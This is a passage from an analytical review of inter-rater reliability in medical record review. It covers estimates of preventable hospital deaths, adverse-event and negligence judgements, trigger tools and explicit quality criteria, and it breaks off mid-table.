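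Definitions vary as much in reviews of women who nearly died in pregnancy or childbirth. In *Preventability of Severe Maternal Morbidity*, Alfonso, Li and colleagues (2026) found 19 studies from high-income countries, with preventability rates from 21% to 76%. Some studies counted only events that reviewers called preventable, while others also counted events where reviewers saw room for better care. In the four studies that allowed a comparison, outside reviewers consistently found more preventable events than the hospital's own staff.

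### The dispute over counting deaths

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine (IOM) estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients in the United States each year. Sox and Woloshin (2000), in *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, examined the two studies behind the estimate and found that nobody had formally assessed the reliability of the judgements about preventability.

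In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, fourteen specialists in internal medicine wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. According to the summary in *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), the reviewers rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable by optimal care, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. After allowing for how long the patients would otherwise have lived and correcting for the variability of the ratings, Hayward and Hofer estimated that optimal care would have given only 0.5% of the patients three months or more of life in good cognitive health.

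Lucian Leape, who had worked on one of the two studies behind the IOM's estimate, rejected the whole exercise in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). He argued that the purpose of analysing an accident is to prevent the next one. An investigator who wants to know why nobody acted on a blood result learns the same lesson whether the patient would have lived for another three hours or three years. Patients also expect a hospital's best efforts whatever their prognosis, so an error matters no less when the patient is dying. Newspapers had converted Hayward and Hofer's percentages into 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year, and Leape thought the paper had encouraged this.

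The argument about purpose is convincing, but it applies equally to the IOM's figures. Leape partly concedes this when he complains that the figure of 98,000 deaths had distracted from the IOM's main message that faulty systems cause most errors.

Leape also objected that the patients were elderly veterans and that fewer than 30 of the deaths had more than two reviews. He added that the 0.5% was based on just seven patients, the 6% who would probably have survived. That doesn't seem quite right, because 0.5% of 111 deaths is about half a patient, so the figure must be a statistical estimate and not a count of people. The sample is still too small and unusual to support a national total.

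Another suspicion was that the reviewers wanted to show that things were not as bad as people said. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, report that the reviews took place in the late 1990s. The IOM's report only came out in November 1999, so most of the reviewers had probably finished before the public controversy began. However, the Harvard study that Leape had worked on had been in print since 1991.

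Leape's strongest point is that the uncorrected figure of 6% was close to the 8% in the Harvard study, so Hayward and Hofer could have presented their results as a confirmation. The dispute was therefore mostly about what to do with the ratings once reviewers had made them.

### How much of a rating comes from the death itself

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues (2016) combined the American reviews with a British set. The British patients were 191 people over 65 who had died after admission for respiratory complaints. Twenty-two hospital consultants wrote 653 reviews of their records, usually three or four per death. The American deaths had between one and fourteen reviews each. The American sample deliberately included extra cases with possible preventable adverse events and excluded patients admitted for comfort care and those with advanced cancer. Both groups of reviewers were trained and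 used structured implicit forms derived from RAND's.

Every reviewer was asked to rate preventability twice, first on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not" and then as a number from 0 to 100. The two ratings matched well, with the five categories accounting for about three quarters of the variation in the numbers. They contradicted each other in only three British reviews, which paired "definitely yes" with an estimate of 5% or less. Although the reviewers evidently understood the scales, they did not agree with one another.

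| Share of the variance in single ratings | Case | Reviewer severity | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, five-point scale | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| British, 0–100 scale | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| American, five-point scale | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| American, 0–100 scale | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

The first column gives the reliability of a single review. It is about the same on both scales, so using a finer scale did not make the answers more precise. The estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.19 to 0.39 for the British five-point ratings and 0.10 to 0.36 for the American ones.

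Correcting fully for how harsh or lenient each reviewer was would raise the reliability of the five-point ratings only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.32 in Britain and from 0.23 to 0.28 in the United States. Differences in severity don't explain most of the disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual reviewers being inconsistent, which could not be measured because no reviewer read the same record twice.

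Agreement was somewhat better in the largest English study, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), in which 67 experienced doctors reviewed 100 deaths from each of 34 hospital trusts. They judged that 123 of the 3,400 deaths (3.6%) were more likely than not avoidable. On a random sample of 486 deaths that two doctors reviewed, kappa was 0.45 (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). If each doctor called 3.6% of deaths avoidable, a kappa of 0.45 means that when one of them did so, the other agreed a little under half the time. That is far better than chance, but probably not enough for a family or a surgeon to accept one doctor's judgement of a particular death.

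Other studies have found similar results. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies published from 1985 to 2017 and found kappas of 0.10 to 0.50 for the preventability of a death and 0.21 to 0.76 for adverse events.

### Agreement about harm without agreement about preventability

Kappa tends to be lower for rare events, which could partly explain the lower kappas for preventable deaths. A small Dutch study, *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), avoids that problem. It tested a hospital committee of specialists that discusses the records of patients who have died. One member studies and presents each record, and the committee decides together whether there was an adverse event and whether it was potentially preventable. The committee reassessed 50 records from earlier years without access to its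 first conclusions.

The committee found 25 adverse events the first time and 28 the second time, with 22 in common, for a kappa of 0.64. Klein and colleagues could compare its verdicts on preventability in 23 cases. The committee repeated its earlier verdict in 15 of them, for a kappa of 0.32. Of the 17 events it had first called potentially preventable, it now considered 7 not preventable. Preventable events were common in both rounds, so rarity does not explain the low kappa.

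Agreement seems to have depended heavily on who presented the case. Kappa for preventability was 0.64 when the same specialist presented it both times and 0.03 when a different one did. These subgroups are tiny, and the confidence interval around 0.03 extends to 0.55. The paper also reports 57% raw agreement for the same-specialist cases, which is inconsistent with a kappa of 0.64 because kappa can't be higher than raw agreement. Judging from the other figures, the verdicts probably matched in about 10 of 12 cases.

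Klein and colleagues blame the disagreement on the lack of a clear definition of preventability. A definition would settle whether reviewers should imagine optimal or merely acceptable care, and whether a 30% chance of survival is enough to call a death preventable. The committee would still have to judge whether a particular patient would have lived. An adverse event, by contrast, often leaves direct evidence in the record, such as a wound infection or a second operation.

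### How unreliable reviews inflate a count

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 deaths (2%) are truly preventable. A reviewer recognises 60% of these, which is 12 deaths, and wrongly flags 4% of the other 980, which is 39. The reviewer therefore reports 51 preventable deaths, or 5.1%. The 39 wrong flags outnumber the 8 missed deaths, despite the lower error rate, because so few of the deaths were preventable. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently, their kappa would be 0.13, near the bottom of the range in the 2019 review.

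The same thing happens with ratings on a scale. In the earlier invented example, the standard deviation was 10 points for the true differences between deaths and 20 points for single ratings. If the average death is 25% preventable and the ratings follow a bell curve, only 0.6% of deaths are truly above 50%, but 10.6% of single ratings are, because noise spreads the ratings out. Using the mean of three reviews would still put 3.9% of deaths above 50%.

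Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007), in *Overestimating outcome rates*, used data from studies of hospital deaths to simulate how measurement error affects estimated rates. With three reviewers per death, a majority vote, and a reliability of about 0.45 for the average of the three reviews, the estimated rate of preventable deaths was 50% to 100% higher than the rate 50 reviewers per death would give. They warn that studies usually overestimate a rate when the true rate is below 20% and the measure has low to moderate reliability, unless the analysis corrects for measurement error.

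Manaseki-Holland and colleagues made such a correction in 2016. In the raw data, 9.3% of the British ratings and 8.6% of the American ones were "probably" or "definitely" preventable. They fitted a model to the ratings, then set the reviewer and residual variances to zero to estimate how a typical reviewer would rate each death without noise. The median rating for British deaths rose only from 10% to 11% preventable, but the range containing the middle half of those deaths narrowed from 3–28% to 7–18%. After the correction, less than 1% of deaths in either country were probably or definitely preventable.

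That result depends on the model, which treats deaths as varying smoothly around an average and would tend to pull a few flagrant cases toward that average along with the noise. The model also treats a lone dissenting reviewer as mistaken. If only one of four physicians notices that nobody read a crucial blood test, that physician's high rating may be the most accurate, but the correction will discount it. The true share of deaths that well-informed reviewers would put above 50% could therefore be higher than the model's estimate.

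Unreliable reviews do not always inflate the count of preventable deaths. In the study by Hogan and colleagues, reviewers flagged 3.6% of deaths as preventable, with a kappa of 0.45. If reviewers make their mistakes independently, these figures are compatible with quite different true rates.

| True rate of avoidable deaths | Share of these the reviewer catches | Share of other deaths wrongly flagged | Flagged | Kappa |
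|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 0.45 |
| 3.6% | 67–68% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 0.45 |
| 5% | 58% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 0.45 |

Two reviews per death can't distinguish between these rows, but more reviews can, and a study in Ottawa took that approach. The design of the English study may also have lowered its figure. When a death showed some sign of having been avoidable, the reviewer discussed it with an expert colleague to reduce false positives. Deaths that the first reviewer had cleared were not discussed, so the procedure could remove false positives but not recover missed cases.

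### What a 50% cut-off leaves out

Even perfect reviewers would produce misleading totals if they counted only deaths that had a more than 50% chance of being prevented by better care. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, give two examples. If 100 patients who died had each had a 60% chance of surviving with better care, better care would have saved about 60, but the cut-off counts all 100. If each had had a 20% chance, better care would have saved about 20, but the cut-off counts none. The total is right only if the overcounting and undercounting happen to be equal. Most hospital deaths probably had a small chance of being prevented, so the cut-off will usually miss a large share of preventable deaths.

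Their remedy is to keep the reviewers' probabilities and average them. This also corrects the inflation caused by noise, if reviewers overestimate as much as they underestimate. But it gives very different answers from the same reviews, as data from the 2016 study show.

| Way of counting | British reviews | American reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of "probably" or "definitely" preventable | 9.3% | 8.6% |
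| Deaths in those categories after removing noise | under 1% | under 1% |
| Average of the 0–100 ratings | 17.5% | 12.4% |

Taken literally, the bottom row means that better care would have saved about one in six of the British patients, even though a typical reviewer would call almost none of the deaths preventable. Both can be true because many small chances add up. The total therefore depends heavily on small differences in the estimates. If physicians write "10%" when they mean 3%, the total more than triples, though the difference would not affect the care of any one patient.

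The method of averaging also affects the estimate. Leape reports that two Harvard statisticians objected to Hayward and Hofer's use of log-odds, a transformation that stretches the differences between small probabilities. For two deaths with chances of 1% and 25%, the ordinary average is 13%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 5.5%. Calculating how many patients better care would have saved requires the ordinary average, so the statisticians had reason to expect the transformation to make the estimate too low.

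Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that any of these totals means much, because they think the ratings at best rank deaths from less to more preventable. There is no evidence that a death rated 40% was twice as preventable as one rated 20%, and physicians are not very good at estimating prognosis. If the ratings only rank deaths, neither a 50% cut-off nor an average can convert them into a number of lives that could have been saved. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggest that reviewers judge the quality of care instead. Reviewers would then not have to guess whether the patient would have survived, but this alone would not make their ratings reliable, since ratings from forms that ask about quality have often been little more reliable.

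Comparing hospitals adds the problem of small samples. The British government planned to rank about 160 hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year, which is 12 or 13 per hospital. If 5% of deaths were preventable, reviewers would find an average of fewer than one preventable death at each hospital. Responding to the plan, Abel and Lyratzopoulos showed that even if half of the reviewed deaths were preventable everywhere, chance alone would make the worst hospital look more than five times as bad as the best. The 2019 review calculated, from the one study that allowed an estimate, that distinguishing reliably between hospitals could take 200 to 300 reviews at each.

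### Estimates from 2020 to 2026

The best-known recent estimate comes from *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin et al., 2020), which pooled eight studies in which physicians reviewed consecutive or randomly selected deaths. The studies covered 12,503 deaths, and the pooled estimate was that 3.1% were preventable. Applied to the United States, this is about 22,000 deaths a year, half of the IOM's lower figure. Two studies gave rates of 0.5% and 1.0% for patients who could have expected to live longer than three months, or at most about 7,150 deaths a year.

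The confidence interval around the 3.1% is fairly narrow, from 2.2% to 4.1%, but pooling reduces only random error. If reviewers in all eight studies wrongly flag a few percent of ordinary deaths, including more deaths only narrows the interval around an inflated figure. And if many deaths have a 20% chance of being preventable, reviewers in all eight studies will leave them out. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how often physicians say that a death was probably preventable, but a much weaker estimate of how many patients better care would save.

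A newer Finnish study reports a higher figure, but it used a broader definition of preventable. In *Preventable in-hospital deaths and years of life lost were uncommon*, Ketola, Ylihärsilä and colleagues (2025) had two physicians independently rate 253 deaths that had not seemed unavoidable on admission. On average, the physicians rated 4.7% as potentially or likely preventable, with "potentially" covering any chance below 50%. Only 1.0% of the ratings were "likely", the category that corresponds to Rodwin and colleagues' threshold. The two physicians chose the same one of five categories for 57% of the deaths, and kappa was 0.52 for whether a death was at least potentially preventable. Among the patients whose deaths they thought likely preventable, only one would probably have lived for more than three months.

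Agreement can be poor when the finding is rare, as in the English prison study. McFadzean and colleagues report that pairs of general practitioners agreed on 92.9% of the records they both reviewed, but kappa was 0.12. If the two doctors reported avoidable harm equally often, then when one reported it, the other did so only about one time in six.

Changes over time should be interpreted with the same caution. The share of deaths judged avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13 among the English deaths that Hogan and colleagues studied. Care may have improved, but the reviewers also recorded more serious illness in the later patients, saw more prominent orders not to resuscitate, and answered a slightly reworded question. Hogan and colleagues add that doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise one another. The share of deaths with at least slight evidence of avoidability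 fell much less, from 11.3% to 9.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from reviewers who still saw a problem but no longer put the chance of survival above 50%.

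## Judging whether care caused an injury and whether it was negligent

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that they suffered an injury, that medical care caused it, and that the care fell below the accepted standard. Researchers who study medical injury ask reviewers the same three questions in that order. Because the reviewers record each judgement separately, researchers can see at which question the reviewers begin to disagree.

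### From injury to negligence

The best-known study of this type is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) reported in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*. They count an injury caused by care as an adverse event only if it prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They define negligence as care below the standard expected of physicians in their community. For example, a bad reaction to an appropriate drug that the patient has never taken before is an adverse event without negligence. Giving the drug would be negligent if the record already showed that the patient was sensitive to it.

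In one of their worked cases, a patient had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. The patient needed the examination and the doctors performed it in the standard way, so the stroke was an adverse event without negligence. In another case, which involved negligence, physicians performing an abortion tore the patient's uterus and colon without noticing. She reported severe pain, but they discharged her without investigating it, and an hour later she was in an emergency room with internal bleeding.

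Causation and negligence are harder to separate when the complaint is that doctors failed to do something. A middle-aged man with rectal bleeding had only a limited examination of the bowel, which found nothing, and his physician reassured him when the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. Care did not cause the cancer, and it caused the delay in diagnosis only if a competent physician would have investigated further. A reviewer therefore has to decide what the standard of care required before attributing any harm to the care.

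The man with COPD in the opening example is a similar case, since his main problem was treatment he did not get. Reviewer A, who thinks the care was acceptable, might find no adverse event, while reviewer B would find a negligent one.

### Agreement at each stage of the Harvard method

The Harvard study covered 30,121 records from 51 hospitals in New York State in 1984. Nurses and medical-records analysts first screened every record for warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room. They flagged 7,817 records, and two physicians independently reviewed nearly all of them. Each physician rated, on a scale up to 6, their confidence that care had caused an injury. If that rating was above 1, they also rated the resulting disability and the evidence of negligence. An average rating of 4 or more, meaning more likely than not, counted as a finding, and a supervising physician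 settled disagreements about adverse events. After weighting the results to represent the whole state, Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event and that negligence caused 27.6% of these events.

Screening matters because no physician will read a record that the screeners pass over. When supervisors rescreened 1% of the records, they found that the original screeners had caught 89% of those the supervisors flagged. In a later, less reassuring study, Klein and colleagues had nurses at a Dutch hospital rescreen the records of 100 patients who had died, using a slightly adapted list of the Harvard warning signs, or triggers. Kappa for whether a record contained any trigger was 0.50. The second screening found a trigger in 20 of 50 records where the first had found none, and five of those 20 contained an adverse event.

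Reviewers in the Dutch study agreed less on triggers that required more judgement. Kappa was 0.78 for an unplanned return to the operating room but 0.04 for "other patient complication". It averaged 0.46 for the triggers that Klein and colleagues classed as objective and 0.28 for the subjective ones.

To test the physicians' judgements, a second team in the Harvard study reviewed all the flagged records at two hospitals again.

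| Finding, in 318 records | Both teams | One team only | Neither team | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | 35 | 34 | 249 | 89% | 0.61 |
| Negligence | 4 | 21 | 293 | 93% | 0.24 |

When one team found an adverse event, the other also found one about two thirds of the time. For findings of negligence, this fell to a little over a quarter. Brennan and colleagues conclude that physicians have difficulty judging whether care met the standard.

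The two kappas are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look, because the teams found negligence in fewer than 5% of the records. The teams would reach the kappa of 0.61 if each recognised 82% of the true adverse events, wrongly flagged 3.6% of the other records, and made its mistakes independently of the other team. If they looked with the same accuracy for something so rare that each flagged only 4.6% of records, their kappa would be 0.17, so rarity alone could explain the whole drop.

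Some of the disagreement about negligence may also have come from disagreement about whether there was an adverse event. A team that found no adverse event had little reason to call the care negligent, and in 34 records only one team found one. The published counts are compatible with all 21 disagreements about negligence being in those 34 records, which would mean the teams agreed perfectly about negligence whenever both found an adverse event. They are also compatible with all 21 being in the 35 records where both teams found one, which would mean agreement there was worse than chance.

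Kappa for negligence rose to 0.49 when Brennan and colleagues counted any evidence of negligence instead of requiring a probability above 50%. The lower threshold made the finding more common, which tends to raise kappa. The physicians may also have often noticed the same lapse but disagreed over whether it was bad enough to count as negligence. On the full confidence scale, the ICC for negligence was 0.41, within the range for structured judgements of overall quality.

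### Individual physicians reading the same record

Two teams of reviewers should agree better than two individuals, since each team pools several opinions. Localio, Weaver and colleagues (1996), in *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care*, studied agreement between individuals. They analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians, who worked independently on records from 51 New York hospitals. The two physicians were in extreme disagreement about whether an adverse event had occurred in 971 pairs (12.9%), and both found one in only 757 (10%). These numbers would give a kappa of about 0.53 even if there had been no milder disagreements.

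The physicians also differed greatly in how readily they found adverse events. After adjustment for the records each had read, the share of records in which a physician found at least slight evidence of an adverse event ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%. If a no-fault compensation scheme relied on one physician per claim, whether some patients were paid would depend mainly on who read the file.

Localio and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about wound infections and least about adverse events they attributed to a missed diagnosis or a lack of treatment. The case of the man with colon cancer probably illustrates why.

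Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians rate outcomes and found no case that all 30 considered an adverse event. Unanimity is hard to reach with so many reviewers. If each physician independently recognised a clear adverse event 95% of the time, all 30 would do so in only about one clear case in five. But the ratings also varied widely between pairs of physicians, and differences in experience, training and attitudes to patient safety did not explain the variation.

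Researchers later used the Harvard method in Utah and Colorado, where Thomas and colleagues tested its reliability on 500 records in 2002. *Measurement of patient safety*, a systematic review by Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues (2016), gives a kappa of 0.19 for this test, the lowest of the ten it lists under preventability. The 0.19 probably refers to negligence, because the review puts the Harvard study's 0.24 for negligence under the same heading and the Utah and Colorado researchers were also counting negligent care. For adverse events, kappa in the main Utah and Colorado study was between 0.40 and 0.57.

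### Closed malpractice claims

Negligent care is rare among hospital patients but much more common among those who sue. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers worked in the relevant specialty, had a day's training and a detailed manual, and averaged 1.6 hours per file. They judged whether there had been an injury and then whether it was due to medical error, meaning that staff failed to carry out a plan as intended or chose the wrong plan. Like judging negligence, this requires a view of what staff should have done, though the trainers stressed that the definition of error was not the legal definition of negligence.

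Second reviewers read about a tenth of the files without knowing what the first had concluded. Across 148 pairs of reviews, kappa was 0.78 for injury and 0.63 for error. Only 3% of all claims involved no injury, so if the 148 files were typical, the injury kappa depends on four or five of them. The 95% confidence interval for error runs from 0.12 to 0.74. The difference between the two kappas could easily be due to chance.

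However, the kappa of 0.63 is much higher than the 0.24 for negligence in the Harvard study. Reviewers here attributed 63% of the injuries to error, so kappa was not lowered by errors being rare. They also had the insurer's whole claim file as well as the medical records.

Reviewers may also have agreed because the files showed how each claim had ended. Studdert and colleagues told reviewers to ignore the result, but they found error in 82% of the injury claims that had led to a payment and 39% of those that had not. If two reviewers shared only this tendency, their kappa would be about 0.19, so knowing about the payment can't explain most of the agreement. Any expert opinions from the litigation in the files could also have influenced both reviewers.

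Agreement about error varied with the type of claim. Kappa was 0.80 for surgery and 0.76 for medication, but 0.56 for obstetrics and 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnosis. Agreement was also lowest for diagnosis in New York, although Studdert and colleagues used different physicians, a different question and much fuller files.

Nearly a quarter of the judgements about error were "close calls", which reviewers placed just above or below 50%. Excluding the claims that the first reviewer had called close raised kappa from 0.63 to 0.80 for error and from 0.42 to 0.63 for diagnosis. Much of the disagreement was therefore about cases that the reviewers recognised as borderline, though courts and insurers still have to decide them.

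### Whether agreement falls as the question moves from fact to standard

Agreement is usually lower on the later question in the chain, but there are exceptions.

| Study | Kappa for injury or adverse event | Kappa for the later question |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.24 (negligence) |
| Utah and Colorado studies | 0.40–0.57 | 0.19 (probably negligence) |
| Studdert and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.63 (error) |
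| Klein and colleagues, repeat committee reviews | 0.64 | 0.32 (preventability) |
| Canadian Adverse Events Study, 2004 | 0.40–0.57 | 0.69–0.76 (preventability) |

The ranges in the table are the bands into which Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues put those studies. In the Canadian study, reviewers agreed more closely on whether an adverse event was preventable than on whether one had occurred.

*Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* (Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2013), a Swedish comparison of review methods, supports the same conclusion. Two physicians in each of two teams judged the same potential adverse events. They agreed on whether care was the cause in 93% of cases in one team and 88% in the other, and on preventability in 100% and 95%. But these are raw percentages from only 30 and 43 events, and the physicians thought most of the adverse events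 were preventable, which makes agreement on preventability easy.

Agreement can also be poor on whether care caused the injury. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers judged the causes of 369 problems that patients had reported a month after leaving a Canadian hospital, before being asked about the standard of care. Kappa between pairs of reviewers was only 0.14 to 0.33 before they reconsidered their ratings.

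These exceptions suggest that agreement depends less on where a question falls in the chain than on what a reviewer must do to answer it. To decide whether care caused a patient's decline, a reviewer may have to imagine how the illness would have gone under different treatment, just as in judging preventability. Two studies asked different questions about missed diagnoses and both found low agreement, which fits this explanation better than a simple division between questions of fact and questions about the standard of care.

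### The Global Trigger Tool

The Harvard method takes a lot of staff time, so in 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American organisation, introduced a quicker alternative called the Global Trigger Tool. Both begin with a search for triggers and end with a physician's judgement, but they differ in most of the details.

| | Harvard method | Global Trigger Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research, often national estimates | Tracking one hospital's rate over time |
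| Triggers | 16–18, broad | 47–55, mostly narrow |
| Screening | Usually one nurse, who reads the record without a time limit | Usually two nurses, who read relevant parts for up to 20 minutes and then reach consensus |
| Physician's part | One or two physicians review the flagged record in detail | One physician confirms or rejects the nurses' findings, generally without reading the record |
| Role of care | More likely than not caused the injury | Caused the injury or contributed to it |
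| Seriousness of injury | Longer stay, disability or death | Extra monitoring, treatment or hospital care, or death |
| Omissions | Included | Excluded |
| Preventability | Rated | Not rated in the original version |

Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues pooled the kappas for whether an adverse event had occurred, which came to 0.65 for the Global Trigger Tool and 0.55 for the Harvard method. Higher agreement with the Global Trigger Tool is to be expected from the definitions. Its reviewers do not have to judge omissions, on which physicians in New York agreed least. They also do not have to decide whether care that plainly contributed to an injury was more than 50% likely to have caused it.

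But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), and results for the Global Trigger Tool ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. The number of reviewers may also have mattered. Studies with at most five reviewers had a pooled kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.52 to 0.54 for larger groups. No study of the Global Trigger Tool used more than 20 reviewers, while one study of the Harvard method used 127. There were too few studies to separate the effect of the tool from that of a small group.

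For preventability, only the Harvard studies could be pooled, and their average kappa was 0.48. At least one of those kappas was for negligence, so the average covers somewhat different questions.

Unbeck and colleagues used both the Harvard method and the Global Trigger Tool on the same 350 orthopaedic admissions in Sweden, with one definition of an adverse event that included omissions. After the physicians' first review, the Harvard team had found 151 of the 160 adverse events that the two teams eventually identified, and the Global Trigger Tool team had found 99. The method may not be the main reason for this difference, because the Harvard team's nurse and one of its physicians knew orthopaedics well, while the Global Trigger Tool team had trained in other specialties and its nurse was new to the hospital's computer system. The Global Trigger Tool team's physicians agreed with each other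 about causation 88% of the time but still missed more than a third of the events.

Reliability figures can't show misses of this kind. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues found no study that had checked either method against an independent source, such as autopsies, clinical registries or direct observation of care.

### Current practice and the SESAME standard

The Global Trigger Tool has become more common than the Harvard method. Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, reviewed 100 studies from 37 countries. Seventy-five of the studies used the Global Trigger Tool and 15 used the Harvard method. Two thirds of the studies did not report how well triggers predicted adverse events. In those that did, an average of 54.5% of positive results from the Global Trigger Tool were confirmed as adverse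 events, compared with 43.9% for the Harvard method.

Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues favour the Global Trigger Tool partly because of such figures, but those for the Harvard method are unreliable. Its reported specificity of 11.5%, the share of patients without an adverse event whom the screeners correctly clear, comes from a single Spanish study. So does the figure that only 37.8% of cleared patients had no adverse event. Calculated from that study's own sensitivity, specificity and rate of adverse events, this share should be about 77%. In most of these studies, the second-stage physician also decides what counts as an adverse event, so a trigger can look like a poor predictor because the physician was wrong.

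Studies often check agreement on only a few records. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a recent study that used the Global Trigger Tool in three hospitals, tested agreement on 35 records, 1% of its sample. The reviewers agreed on 30 of them, for a kappa of 0.59. With so few records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.92, or from poor to excellent agreement. The reviewers then discussed the other five records until they agreed on all 35, but that does not show whether two of them would have agreed on the remaining 99% of the sample.

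The SESAME reporting standard, which Griffey and colleagues published in September 2026, is meant to ensure that papers report such details. Several of its 44 items concern the reviewers. Authors should state how they recruited the reviewers, what qualifications the reviewers had, and whether they had experience of judging adverse events as well as clinical expertise. Authors should also describe the training and any standard that reviewers had to meet before starting work. In one of the examples, reviewers had to reach a kappa of 0.8 with a researcher, which few of the physicians in the studies above would have done. Reviewers who fell short received further training, and the project moved them to other work if they still could not reach that level.

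Other items cover the judgement itself. Authors should say whether reviewers worked alone or together, how they settled disagreements, whether they had a time limit, whether omissions counted, and whether care had to cause the injury or only contribute to it. They should also report the cutoff they used on any rating scale, because *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, an earlier systematic review, found that some studies counted a score of 2 out of 6 for causation as an adverse event, while others required a 4.

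Griffey and colleagues ask researchers to assess the reliability of their study's outcomes, such as harm and preventability, and to report how they calculated it and under what conditions they tested it. They set no minimum reliability, let researchers choose the statistic, and do not ask for the two-by-two counts behind a kappa. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues had wanted to use those counts to pool agreement on positive and negative findings separately, but most of the studies they reviewed had not published them.

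## What explicit criteria gain in agreement and lose in coverage

Physicians reviewing the same record agree least when each must decide what the staff should have done. Explicit criteria specify this in writing before the review begins. Reviewers then tend to agree more, as Lilford and colleagues' 2007 review suggested, but they may no longer be measuring exactly what physicians mean by good care.

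### The parts of a criterion

A well-built criterion defines which patients it applies to, what they should have received, which exceptions excuse its absence, and what evidence the reviewer has to find in the record. The ventilation item on the COPD list that Hutchinson and colleagues used has all four: a blood pH below 7.35, ventilatory support, possible reasons for withholding it, and entries in the notes for each. One of the possible reasons is "no facilities". Whoever scores the answers has to decide in advance whether that counts as an exception, because a lack of equipment explains the omission but the patient still went without ventilatory support.

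Once the list of criteria is complete, reviewers no longer decide which parts of the care matter, what standard to apply or how much weight to give each lapse. They only have to find the right entry in the record and read it correctly.

Trained staff apply explicit criteria fairly consistently. In *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003), 20 nurses with two weeks' training compared patients' records with 439 indicators covering 30 conditions and preventive care. In a 4% sample of patients whose records were reviewed twice, kappa was 0.83 for whether the patient had a given condition, 0.76 for whether an indicator applied to them, and 0.80 for whether the care met it. Software further reduced the nurses' discretion by determining, for example, whether blood pressure readings amounted to high blood pressure. These kappas are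 far above Goldman's mean of 0.31 for peer assessments, but they measure agreement on single items, not on the quality of care as a whole.

### Two reviewers and ten items

Suppose a woman comes into hospital with worsening COPD and a pH of 7.31. She promptly gets the right drugs but no ventilation mask, and she recovers and goes home. Reviewer A calls her care satisfactory, but Reviewer B calls it unsatisfactory because the team should have tried a mask and nobody specified how much oxygen she should have, which is risky in COPD.

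They then score her care on ten items. Both find that staff measured her breathing rate, took blood gases, did an electrocardiogram, took a chest X-ray, filed the X-ray report, and prescribed antibiotics, nebulised bronchodilators and steroids. Neither finds an entry specifying the oxygen level. The tenth item is ventilatory support or a recorded reason for its absence. Her notes include the entry "not for intensive care". A accepts this as a reason, but B objects that a patient can be ventilated through a mask on an ordinary ward.

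A's score is 90% and B's is 80%. Their verdicts were on opposite sides of the line, but their scores differ by only one item, because they disagree about four words in the notes. A rule added to the list can settle this for all later reviewers by stating whether a decision against intensive care also excuses the lack of a mask.

B still thinks the omission put the woman in danger, but the list weights every item equally, so the omission counts as only one item in ten. If the hospital sets a pass mark of 85%, A and B will again reach opposite verdicts.

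### The same reviewers using both methods

The main direct comparison is the 2010 study by Hutchinson and colleagues, in which 38 reviewers at nine English hospitals assessed 684 records of patients admitted with worsening COPD or heart failure. Sixteen reviewers were doctors in specialist training, 13 were specialist nurses or other clinical staff, and nine were audit staff without clinical training. Each reviewer first judged the care holistically, with comments and a score from 1 to 10 for care overall, and then checked the same record against a list of 37 criteria for COPD or 33 for heart failure. They completed 1,473 holistic and 1,389 criterion-based reviews. The reviewers had a day's training and copies of the national guidelines, but the researchers deliberately did not train them to a common standard for the holistic scores.

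The table gives the agreement among reviewers of the same type. Most groups were pairs, and one consisted of three doctors.

| Reviewers | Holistic, pooled ICC | Holistic, each group | Criteria, pooled ICC | Criteria, each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.52 | −0.44, −0.03, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.64, 0.65, 0.65, 0.96 |
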